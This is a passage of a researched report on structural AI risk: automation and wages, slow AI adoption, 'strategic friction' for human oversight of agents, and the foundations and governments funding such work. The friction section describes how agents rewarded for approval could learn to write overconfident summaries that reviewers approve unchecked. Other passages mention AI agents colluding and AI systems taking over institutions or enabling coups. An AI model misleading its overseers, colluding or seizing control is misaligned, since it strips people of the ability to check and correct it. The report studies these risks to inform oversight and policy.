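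The evidence that such language shifts blame is thin. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, points out that the law holds people and organisations responsible, not tools. It warns that phrases like "the AI decided" could help companies escape that responsibility. This warning is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and the review calls for controlled, long-term studies of how such framing affects people's sense of agency.

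These critics mostly have rogue or inevitable AI in mind, but the same objection applies to "gradual disempowerment". The abstract of *Gradual Disempowerment* describes AI replacing human labour and weakening human control, without mentioning employers. The word "gradual" can make the loss sound like something nobody chose. It also suggests that the serious harm lies ahead, although algorithms already set some nurses' pay.

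Kulveit's group reasonably replies that a firm that refuses to automate may lose to one that doesn't. In the CBS News example, replacing the head of Hammer Co. would only change who bought the robots. But this is a better defence of the hammer company than of whoever writes the rules for all hammer companies, and a company that pays to change those rules can't claim that competition left it no choice. An April 2026 report by the AI Now Institute describes how the companies behind "Uber for nursing" apps, which let hospitals hire nurses by the shift, lobby states to rewrite staffing rules. Mateescu and colleagues describe technology companies setting up political committees to defeat legislators who favour AI regulation.

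Foreign rivals are a harder case because no legislature can bind them. Still, theorists of structural risk could accept most of this criticism by naming who automates, buys and lobbies. This would change their theory very little and make it easier to see where a law might help.

### Who steers automation, and who gains

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at MIT, have probably done the most to explain how these choices affect wages. They shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson for work on institutions and prosperity. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue against the belief that new technology raises wages automatically, which they call the "productivity bandwagon". A machine can raise demand for workers if it helps them do more or creates new jobs for them, but it may not if it only replaces them. Even when technology raises output, workers usually need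 some bargaining power to share in the gains.

Their 2024 paper *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* illustrates this with the British cotton industry. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, so hand weavers were at first in great demand. Then factory owners introduced power looms, and the weavers' earnings collapsed. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, had believed that machinery would benefit all classes, but in 1821 he conceded that it could hurt workers. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, most workers began to gain only once industry had created new kinds of work and workers had won more political power.

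Acemoglu and Johnson expect that if a few companies keep designing AI mainly to replace people, most people will lose income and influence while a small elite gains. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo traced 50 to 70 percent of the changes in America's wage structure over four decades to groups of workers whose routine tasks machines had taken over. Economists disagree about how much of the change came from automation rather than trade or weaker unions, but few think automation's share is trivial.

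Acemoglu expects AI to have a modest effect on the economy over the next decade. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he starts from estimates that AI could affect about 20 percent of the work in the American economy, and that firms would find it worthwhile to automate about 23 percent of that within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all work. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by around 14 percent, total productivity rises by 4.6 percent of 14 percent, or about 0.66 percent over the decade.

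The calculation is easy to check, but it depends heavily on its inputs, which come from early studies of chatbots. If AI agents can now finish long jobs alone, firms could automate a larger share of work and save more on each task. Tripling both the share and the savings would raise the gain to about 6 percent. Even a small gain could still be bad for workers. Acemoglu worries about "so-so" automation, such as supermarket self-checkouts, which replaces people without making the economy much richer.

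Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to stop taxing labour more heavily than machinery and software, because the gap rewards firms for replacing people. They would also give workers a say in how employers use technology, and fund research into tools that help workers do new things. An electrician, for example, might use such a tool to diagnose faults that now need a specialist.

This remedy works only if people still do some tasks better than machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse once machines can do everything, even if governments have steered the technology sensibly until then. Acemoglu doubts that such machines are close, and this probably separates him from Kulveit's group more than any disagreement about power does.

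### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil* at Princeton, expect people to remain in charge. Narayanan contributed to *Artificial Power* or gave feedback on it, but the report is much more hostile to the technology than he is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, he and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to have large effects, but over decades.

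After an AI method is invented, someone has to build a useful product from it, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners also redesigned the building and the jobs inside it.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They also expect caution wherever mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, for example, have good reason to test new programs for predicting sepsis more carefully. One widely used program looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers studied it in hospitals.

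The figures on working hours are for 2024, and AI use has grown since then. In the survey Anthropic cited in 2025, the share of American employees using AI at work had doubled in two years. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that people can use a tool without depending on it. But gradual disempowerment could also take decades, so slow adoption doesn't rule it out and would mainly give people more time to respond.

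Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI does more, a growing share of jobs will consist of instructing it and checking its work. They argue that firms would be harmed by deploying poorly controlled AI, and so would have reason to keep people involved. They also write that if AI is a "normal" technology, as they believe, problems such as inequality, worse working conditions and concentrated power matter more than the catastrophes that AI safety researchers usually discuss.

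They recommend resilience, which doesn't require anyone to predict a particular harm. For instance, they would protect the free press and fair labour markets, and build several defences against cyberattacks. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, partly because that would concentrate power. Some of the people who worry most about coups disagree, because they see a stolen or tampered model as the greater danger.

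### Strategic friction

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI makes people worse at supervising it, which would matter more if more people spent their days doing it. Avijit Ghosh works with Mitchell at Hugging Face, and Samir Passi is at Data & Society. Mitchell and Ghosh had previously gone further, arguing in a paper with two colleagues that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell* introduces that paper.

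The argument goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation." A machine that handles all the routine work gives its operator no practice, then hands over control in an emergency, when skill matters most. Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents make this worse. An agent may ask for permission dozens of times a day, until the user approves without reading. It also produces plans and records faster than anyone can check them. Experienced programmers have coped by assuming that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes the automatic tests.

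Training could reinforce the problem. Suppose a tired user approves an agent's work because the summary sounds confident, and the developer treats the approval as a sign of success. The next version of the agent will tend to write more confident summaries, which are easier to approve. This could happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval and approval no longer means that someone has checked the work.

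As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose strategic friction, the deliberate checks that she described to CBS News. They list four kinds, and an accounts department that uses an agent to pay invoices could combine them. A clerk might write down whether she would pay a bill before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence her. She might also choose whether to see the recommendation at all. Before an unusually large payment, the program could prompt her to say what evidence would change her mind. And the department could block the agent from sending money abroad until she had checked the recipient herself.

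They also recommend measures such as making staff do some of the work without AI and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They admit that this testing is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff. Data & Society's research on Amazon gives good reason to take this risk seriously. A union could reasonably ask for a rule that managers may order a break or more training after a missed error, but may not dismiss anyone for it.

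Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't prove that workers can't adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper reviews other people's studies, including early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. It doesn't test whether friction helps people who supervise agents over long periods. A known difficulty with friction is that users seem to dislike systems that make them think harder.

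The idea has some appeal to managers. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* recommends similar "speed bumps" for work with generative AI, because people tend to fix on an AI's answer even when they know it may be wrong.

Kulveit and his co-authors suggest limits on what AI may decide, and RAND proposes a minimum number of people in important decisions. Both ideas are close to friction. Mitchell arrives at friction out of concern for skill and accountability, whereas Kulveit's group worries that organisations will stop needing people. The two communities seldom cite each other, but Mitchell and colleagues do cite the study of Claude conversations that Douglas and Duvenaud helped to supervise.

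The two arguments also complement each other. Mitchell told CBS News that developers and employers should both build in friction. But friction takes time, and in a competitive market a firm that removes it may undercut one that keeps it. Kulveit's argument suggests that firms in such a market won't keep friction voluntarily, so a law would have to require it of everyone. Such a law would achieve little, Mitchell's argument suggests, if the people it kept in place approved everything the AI gave them.

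| Group | People | What they expect for human influence | Main remedy | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Kak, Myers West, Brennan, Khlaaf | Companies and governments are taking it from workers and the public | Worker organising and strict legal limits | Past uses of AI in workplaces and public services |
| DAIR | Gebru, Miceli, Williams | Employers and AI companies are taking it from workers | Accountable builders and research led by workers | Workers' own investigations and interviews |
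| Data & Society | Mateescu, Nguyen, Akanegbu, Passi | Employers are taking it from workers | Bargaining over how employers use AI | 15 interviews with 21 experts; fieldwork in Atlanta |
| MIT economists | Acemoglu, Johnson | It depends on whether firms design AI to replace people or to help them | Fairer taxes and tools that create new work | Economic history and wage data |
| "AI as normal technology" | Narayanan, Kapoor | People keep it, and do more supervising | Resilience | The slow spread of earlier technologies |
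| Hugging Face and Data & Society | Mitchell, Ghosh, Passi | Supervisors lose the skills they need | Strategic friction | Studies of automation and human oversight |

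## Funders from the AI safety movement

Scholars of AI ethics and labour get some of their funding from large general foundations. Researchers who study gradual disempowerment or AI-enabled coups depend more on a few rich people who worried about advanced AI long before ChatGPT. The best known are Jaan Tallinn and the couple Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune comes from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded.

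### How the money moves

Moskovitz and Tuna mostly rely on Coefficient Giving to choose grants for their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's staff look for promising projects, investigate them and recommend a sum. Longview Philanthropy advises other wealthy donors in a similar way, and Tallinn relies on a panel of outside evaluators. Funders also hold open calls for proposals, and some donors simply give to an organisation they like. Forethought told Manifund that its $5.2 million came from private donors and institutions.

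*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists rough sums for each funder. They cover all AI safety work, not just structural risk, and many are guesses based on public records. Some money appears twice, for example when Coefficient Giving pays a group that then makes its own grants.

| Funder | Main source of money | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Staff (FTE) |
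|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | — | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Manifund | Donors who use its site | $6 million | $6 million | 1 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Donations | $3 million | — | 1 |

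### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger. Roughly a third went to AI, and the rest went to causes such as malaria, farm animals and housing. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. The *Bulletin*'s higher estimate of $400 million includes a general fund for catastrophic risks. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

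The largest grants are for technical research. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. The Resolution grant is about thirty times Forethought's larger 2026 budget.

The biggest recent grant related to structural risk is probably $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity and adding programmes on the economics of AI, which are only part of what the grant supports. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies grant records, also lists $3.6 million from January 2025 for research at MIT on AI trends and impacts. Both grants count as related work because neither is mainly about people losing influence.

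In 2026 Coefficient Giving also asked for proposals on global health and wellbeing in a world with transformative AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) gives the budget as $10–30 million, with applications open until 21 August. Coefficient Giving wanted research and policy work on how AI might help or harm people, especially in poorer countries, rather than new AI tools for particular diseases. The call would seem to cover a study of how a country could keep its clinics open after losing export jobs to AI, but it might not cover a study of whether that country's government would still listen to its citizens.

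An earlier call came closer to addressing a gap that Hadshar had noticed, the lack of research on how AI might stop people from understanding what is happening around them. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on forecasting and sound reasoning offered $8–10 million for projects such as fact-checking tools and tests of whether people are better informed after talking to a model. Its reasoning was partly structural. It expected AI companies to fix glaring errors, such as invented court cases, because customers would complain, but to have less reason to fix subtle biases that don't hurt sales. Coefficient Giving closed the call on 7 February 2026, and by 25 February it was winding down the fund behind it. It still planned to review the applications it had, but expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced.

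Good Ventures declined to fund Forethought, but Coefficient Giving endorsed it. The people behind the endorsement knew the group well, because Tom Davidson worked at Coefficient Giving until he left for Forethought in 2025. Berger writes that he was sad to lose him and that Forethought is an excellent home for such research. Donors who trust Coefficient Giving's judgement may give because of its endorsement, but it is unclear how much of Forethought's $5.2 million came that way.

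Coefficient Giving also offers career-transition funding to individuals. When Hadshar announced her guide to power concentration, one of the funder's grantmakers replied that people with plans in this area could apply to their team for it. The grantmaker hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on the risk by 2027, and expected the first fifty to find it difficult. The offer is general, with no budget set aside for work on power concentration.

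Berger says there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan, and he wants to hire researchers who can bridge it. His example is a paper on using AI labour for safety research, but a grantmaker may also find *AI-enabled coups* convincing and still not know whom to fund, or for what. This gap may explain why theories of structural risk attract so little money.

### Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund

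The barrister Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. It designs giving strategies for major donors, recommends grants to them, and runs its own funds, including a Frontier AI Fund. It directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. The *Bulletin*'s forecast of $350 million for 2026 is less certain because it assumes the second half of the year will match the first. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the *Bulletin* doubles that increase.

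Longview's clearest link to structural risk is its endorsement of Forethought. Donors who follow its advice may give money that never passes through Longview's accounts, so the total in those accounts is a poor guide to how much it has raised for any one subject.

The Long-Term Future Fund suits people who are starting out. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Someone who wanted to spend six months on one of Raymond Douglas's historical case studies could reasonably apply. The fund is going through a transition that may delay its grants. It hasn't published a report on its grants for a long time, so the estimate of $3 million for 2025 is uncertain, and it is hard to tell how much has gone to structural work.

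### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much more open about its grants. In its 2025 round it recommended $34.33 million in grants, above the $10–20 million it had expected, and all of it was Tallinn's money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies 86 percent of the funding as AI and 7 percent as biosecurity.

The fund uses a method it calls the S-process. Each evaluator records how useful successive amounts of money would be to each applicant. For example, an evaluator might think that a group's first $200,000 is very valuable because it pays for its only researcher, and that the next $200,000 is worth much less. Tallinn makes a similar estimate of how much he wants to rely on each evaluator. Software then simulates many ways of dividing his money among them, and he can adjust the result.

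The Survival and Flourishing Fund assigns its evaluators to a main track or to one of two smaller tracks, for fairness and freedom. It created the tracks in 2024 because it thought that a single bipartisan panel might neglect values that people associate with the left or the right. The fund defines a free society as one where people can pursue their goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. Its *S-Process Tracks* (2026) argues that AI makes it easier to control people and could let those who already have an advantage make that advantage permanent. These are structural concerns, though the fund doesn't use that word.

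Several of the organisations that the fund supported in 2025 work on structural risk or near it.

| Organisation | Total recommended | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | Main track, $1,530,000 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | Freedom track, $749,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $756,000 | Average of all evaluators, $431,000 |
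| ACS Research | $706,000 | Freedom track, $689,000 |
| Center for Humane Technology | $468,000 | Main track, $344,000 |
| Effective Institutions Project | $378,000 | Freedom track, $356,000 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $195,000 | Fairness track, $195,000 |
| Forethought | $103,000 | Main track, $66,000 |

Grants to ACS Research and Forethought, which do the most dedicated work on this list, totaled $809,000, or 2.4 percent of the round. This overstates dedicated funding, because both groups also study other subjects. The $706,000 grant to ACS Research was still large for the group's size, enough to pay seven people for more than a year at the lowest salary it advertised in 2025. However, Survival and Flourishing Fund made $306,000 of it a matching pledge, which ACS Research receives only if other donors also contribute.

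The freedom track supplied almost all of ACS Research's grant, but its evaluators assigned only $6,000 to Forethought, the main organisation studying how someone might use AI to seize power. They may have thought that Forethought had enough money from other donors. The fairness track gave ACS Research nothing, although Kasirzadeh was one of its three evaluators. The fairness track ended up with only $1.8 million to recommend, compared with nearly $14 million for the freedom track. So evaluators can share a willingness to fund concerns about power and still choose different organisations.

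The fund kept its three tracks for 2026, with $10–20 million planned for the main one and $2–4 million for a smaller one. It expected to start announcing the main round's results in September.

### The Future of Life Institute's programme

In the summer of 2024, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced an open call devoted entirely to one structural risk, AI-driven power concentration (*New $4 million grants program!*). FLI offered up to $4 million for projects that would reduce this risk. It expected to give each project $100,000 to $500,000 and to support some for up to three years.

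Months before Drago and Laine published *The Intelligence Curse*, FLI's call described a world in which AI would make most people "economically irrelevant and politically impotent". It also covered a case in which AI systems had taken over political and economic institutions, leaving no human in charge. FLI treated power concentration more broadly than the researchers who study coups do.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, 13 projects won awards, and FLI hoped they would start a larger field. One team is building an index of how AI helps authoritarian rule in established democracies as well as dictatorships. Including democracies matters because much of the research on coups is about how a democracy might fail. Another team is reviewing the laws on AI-enabled mass surveillance to find weak points that a government could abuse.

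Formation Research received money to forecast how likely various kinds of lock-in are and to develop tests for whether an AI system adds to the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology, working with the Institute for Law & AI, is writing guidance for American agencies on antitrust cases against AI companies. For example, if the government wanted to break up a company whose models the military used, officials would have to decide how much weight to give national security. Without clear guidance, a company could cite national security to escape almost any case.

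OpenMined's project concerns control of data. AI companies train their models on news articles and research, and the people who produced them can often do little except sue or block access. OpenMined is building a prototype in which a newspaper keeps its articles on its own computers, answers an AI company's queries there and gets a payment for each answer. This could give publishers some bargaining power, as long as the company hasn't already copied the articles.

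FLI also paid for journalism. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is investigating how AI developers gain political and military influence, and CalMatters and The Markup are tracking the developers' lobbying and campaign contributions. Mila, the Montreal institute, is simulating online discussions to test defences against AI-driven manipulation. The Center for AI Safety planned another call for research on safeguards that people can't easily remove from open models.

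The call had invited work on redistribution in a world where labour has little value, but none of these nine projects is about income. The programme therefore funded no work on an important part of the intelligence curse, though FLI also started the Windfall Trust.

FLI said in advance that it was unlikely to fund proposals that dismissed AI's rapid progress or the need for safety, or that equated making AI widely available with democratising it. It also discouraged projects that would transfer power to AI systems or that only repeated existing remedies against concentrated power. The last rule makes sense for a small programme that wants new ideas, since $4 million wouldn't add much to ordinary antitrust work. But it would have made applying harder for unions and consumer groups, whose best remedies are often old ones. The rule about AI's progress could also have put off researchers who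 share AI Now's view that weak AI systems are already doing harm.

FLI announced up to $4 million and may have spent more, but the total is uncertain. A secondary database lists about $5.6 million, while FLI's own page has neither a total nor the size of any award. The $5.6 million figure is possible, since an average of about $430,000 across 13 projects would fit the range FLI had planned for, but it is 40 percent above the advertised maximum. Tax filings don't settle the total. Based on those filings, Grantable reports that FLI made 12 grants worth $6.3 million in 2024, but this covers all its programmes. Some of the 13 awards may date from 2025, and FLI warned applicants that it might pay them through a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity, in which case the grants might not appear in FLI's own filings.

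The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also gave 16 researchers $15,000 each in 2024 to study topics such as AI's effects on poverty and labour markets, or to design global institutions for governing AI. FLI's *2025 Grants* include general support for CARMA, which researches the risks of transformative AI to society, and money for "Unmasking AI", which examines the relationship between large technology companies and governments. According to Granted AI's summary of another programme, FLI supported a group that mobilises trade unions in Germany and Greece to defend workers against misuse of AI, the remedy that AI Now's researchers favour most.

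### Newer calls

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* describes a larger funding call than FLI's. Astralis ran it with Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit. They planned to spend around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and set a deadline of 23 October 2026. Middle powers are countries that matter in AI but are unlikely to build the most capable systems first, such as Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea. Yoshua Bengio is one of the advisers.

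Astralis and Macroscopic want to know how these countries could gain influence over AI and use that influence to make the technology safer. A country that makes essential parts for chips might ask for safety inspections in return for supplying them. One of their reasons, for which they link to Forethought's coups paper, is that whoever controls the first such systems, even a small group, might have power that nobody else could check. But the call is mostly about power between states. Japan could gain influence over Washington while ordinary Japanese people lost influence over their own government. The call is therefore dedicated to that one structural question and only indirectly relevant to gradual disempowerment.

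Macroscopic usually focuses on preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AIs. The Cooperative AI Foundation specialises in cooperation. Its early grants include $150,974 for Eugene Vinitsky's work on how AI systems can adapt safely to new teammates (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). The foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers doctoral students $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing, with applications due by 20 December 2026. Unlike earlier rounds, it doesn't pay tuition or living costs, so it will mostly help people who already have a place and an income.

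The fellowship is for research on AI systems that have different goals and must deal with one another. This fits the part of DeepMind's definition of structural risk that concerns harm from interactions among several AI systems. A student could study how trading agents might cause a crash without any of them malfunctioning, the danger described in *Virtual Agent Economies*. The foundation excludes research on aligning one AI with one person and on helping people cooperate over how to build AI, so a thesis on why governments fail to agree on limits to automation would probably not qualify.

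### Few donors and a narrow agenda

Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) that too much depends on a single funder. He compares this to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He considers a field over-concentrated if no other funder could take over when the main one leaves, and thinks many of Coefficient Giving's grantees are in that position. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. If one grantmaker dislikes an idea, nobody else may be able to pay for it, and applicants learn to propose what they expect the grantmaker to like.

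The *Bulletin*'s figures mostly support his claim. Coefficient Giving accounted for about 70 percent of the AI safety money listed for 2025, almost seven times Longview's share and more than eleven times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. If all the 2026 forecasts came true, its share would fall to a little over half, mainly because of growth at Longview and a new entrant, the OpenAI Foundation.

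Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, plans to give away about $20 million using a faster version of Tallinn's S-process. Its initial funding comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. The fund gives applicants another panel of evaluators, but much of the money still comes from existing donors.

Berger writes in his letter that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its funding across approaches that would help in many different futures. He also warns against "strategic funders" who think they have all the answers and treat grantees like subcontractors. If staff instead fund whatever meets a common standard of cost-effectiveness, they can back strategies they wouldn't have thought of. In 2025 Coefficient Giving also directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much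 as the year before.

This answer seems sincere, but it addresses only part of the charge. Openness to different strategies doesn't help a group that the main donor prefers not to fund, as happened to Forethought. Lewars quotes Coefficient Giving as saying that it can usually point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If that is right, some of the best work goes unfunded for reasons unrelated to its quality. The end of the Forecasting Fund also shows how much applicants depend on one organisation, whose internal decision shrank the budget for a whole line of work within weeks.

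Tallinn's fund has tried harder to bring in other views. It uses evaluators with different politics, publishes most of their names, and offers matching pledges meant to make grantees less reliant on Tallinn. He still makes the final adjustments to how his money is given away.

Practical limits may explain the small sums better than narrow donors do. Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits its grants more than anything else, and staff can move money faster by funding a big laboratory's expansion than by vetting ten historians. Structural risk also has few organisations that could spend a large grant. Both explanations are probably true, and they reinforce each other, because few people will start an organisation on a subject that nobody seems to fund. FLI's call avoided this problem on a small scale by announcing the money first.

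Having more independent funders also carries a risk. Lewars concedes that when several can each act alone, a harmful project needs only one enthusiastic funder. The risk is especially important for research on power grabs, because a careless grantee might publish something that helps someone plan one. Lewars replies that a dozen or so large funders could consult each other, while a single dominant funder has no peers to dissuade it from a mistake. His argument is good, though he admits to a conflict of interest, since he runs an advisory business and a fund that could gain from it.

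He thinks the most likely rivals to Good Ventures are Anthropic's co-founders and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Their money would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. But researchers who study how the head of an AI company might seize power would then rely on donors whose wealth comes from such companies.

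## Foundations, governments and companies that fund work on AI and society

Much of the money for work on AI and society comes from outside the AI safety movement. Large American foundations, the British government and AI companies run programmes on jobs, public services and who gets a say over AI. These subjects overlap with structural risk, though the funders seldom use that term.

### Humanity AI

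Ten American philanthropies set up Humanity AI, a joint fund to steer AI towards the public good: the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. In October 2025 they pledged $500 million (Cummings, 2026, *Humanity AI's First $18M*), over five years according to Granted AI. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, slightly more than Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave to AI safety in 2025.

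The fund awarded its first grants in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* includes $10 million reserved for an open call, so the fund had awarded about $8 million. Ten organisations received $500,000 each. AI Now's grant was for work on AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and DAIR's was for connecting researchers who work inside their own communities. The other eight recipients were the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Council on Foreign Relations, the Partnership on AI, the Pulitzer Center, TechEquity, Student Defense, Kinfolk Tech and the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice.

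The remaining $3 million pays for AI Civics, which Data & Society leads with the Digital Public Library of America. The project will bring people together in libraries to discuss how communities could direct the use of AI. About half of the $8 million therefore went to projects under the three institutes that study how workers lose influence to employers.

In September 2026, Humanity AI opened its $10 million *Open Call for Proposals*, which offers $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years to groups in the United States that work on education, on labour and the economy, or on the arts and humanities. The people most affected by AI must set the project's goals and run it themselves. For example, a coalition of workers could apply for money to fight AI surveillance in their workplace. Humanity AI won't fund projects that mainly teach people to use AI, promote particular tools or do research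 without any community action. Applicants whose projects rely on an AI model get priority if anyone can download that model.

A safety funder would judge the same applicants very differently. Tallinn's evaluators backed ACS Research, which would fail two of Humanity AI's criteria because it is based in Prague and mostly does research. A union running an ordinary bargaining campaign would suit Humanity AI well, but the Future of Life Institute discouraged projects that only repeated existing remedies. Humanity AI's preference for open models would also worry many people who study coups.

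Each approach covers much of what the other leaves out. Still, a fund that excludes research and pays for dozens of local campaigns but few evaluations may not learn which campaigns gave people more say. The May grants reduce this problem a little, because several of the recipients are research organisations.

One member, the Siegel Family Endowment, describes the purpose in openly political terms. In *Who Controls AI?*, it says the call aims to find organisations that can "expand who has power over AI's trajectory".

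### Schmidt Sciences

Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024. In January 2026 its AI at Work programme awarded just over $3 million to 19 field studies (Schmidt Sciences, 2026). More than 300 people had applied. Each award is worth up to $200,000, and the average is probably around $160,000.

The reviewers included David Autor of MIT, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Ioana Marinescu and John List, as well as J-PAL, an MIT centre that specialises in randomised trials, and the UN research institute UNU-WIDER. Acemoglu and Johnson don't share Schmidt's optimism about jobs, so it would be hard to argue that the founder's views determined who won.

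One study will follow Uber and Lyft drivers through bank and credit card records to see how they cope when driverless Waymo taxis arrive. Johanna Barop, a doctoral student at Oxford, will test whether firms use AI in ways that are better for staff when staff help decide how to introduce it. Another study concerns job seekers in Sierra Leone who reach an AI model by text message. In Southeast Asia, researchers are randomising the rollout of an AI tool across more than 1.2 million small businesses. ESSEC, a French business school, reports that the team studying customised AI tools in East African banks received $200,000.

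Field experiments are weaker at detecting structural harms. Suppose a bank gives an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its loan officers and finds that they process more loans without losing their jobs. That is good evidence about the tool, but it doesn't show what happens when every bank has the tool and needs fewer officers to handle the same number of borrowers. The comparison group would be losing jobs too, so the experiment could miss the loss entirely. The study of taxi drivers comes closer to measuring such effects because it covers a whole local market under pressure from a new competitor. So does Kristina McElheran's project at Toronto, which links a survey of how American firms use AI to employment records going back to 2017.

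The programme's 2026 round focuses more on job loss. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing quantitative social science research* names two priorities, worker displacement and scientific productivity, and lists Erik Brynjolfsson's Stanford lab among the new partners. The grants are again worth up to $200,000 and go to early-career researchers.

### Government money

The British government funds research on AI's wider effects mainly through the AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* defines its subject as the broader risks to society from deploying AI, beyond what any single model can do. AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* traces the field to sociotechnical research and the engineering of safe infrastructure. Funding was to start at £4 million and rise to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government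 unveils AI safety research funding details*.

In this first batch, AISI gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the more than 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London won a grant for *Work for AI Safety*, a project on what workplaces need to counter systemic risks. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists all 20 projects.

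Going by the titles, perhaps six of the 20 concern structural risk as Google DeepMind or Kulveit's group defines it. Three are about workers and public employees who have to use or supervise AI. The other three study groups of AI agents, partly to see whether the agents might collude without being designed to. Most of the rest try to prevent particular failures, such as an AI system giving bad medical advice or a wearable device invading someone's privacy. These are useful subjects, but a single developer could prevent many of the harms through better engineering.

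That programme has closed to new applications. AISI's later Challenge Fund lists societal resilience as one of four priorities, alongside safeguards, control and alignment, according to Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*. The fund pays £50,000 to £200,000, normally at the end of the project and only after AISI approves a final report, though it may sometimes pay in stages. A university can carry those costs for a year, but a small nonprofit probably can't. Humanity AI, by contrast, tries to pay at the start.

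Governments have put more money into alignment. The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025, has given out over £27 million, more than three times the planned total for systemic safety. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The coalition behind the project includes the research agency ARIA, UK Research and Innovation, the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, Schmidt Sciences and several AI companies. Nora Ammann worked at ARIA when she co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. AISI says that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million but does not say how much ARIA contributed.

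Economists could apply too. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a guide for applicants, invites work on the incentives of AI agents and the equilibria they might settle into. One of the 60 grants went to Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues, who work on mechanism design. This branch of economics designs rules under which self-interested people produce a good result, such as an auction in which bidders do best by bidding honestly. The group wants to find similar rules for AI systems and will also study what designers could gain by making an AI forget things. For example, a company might make a negotiating agent forget a confidential offer once the talks fail, which a person can't do on request.

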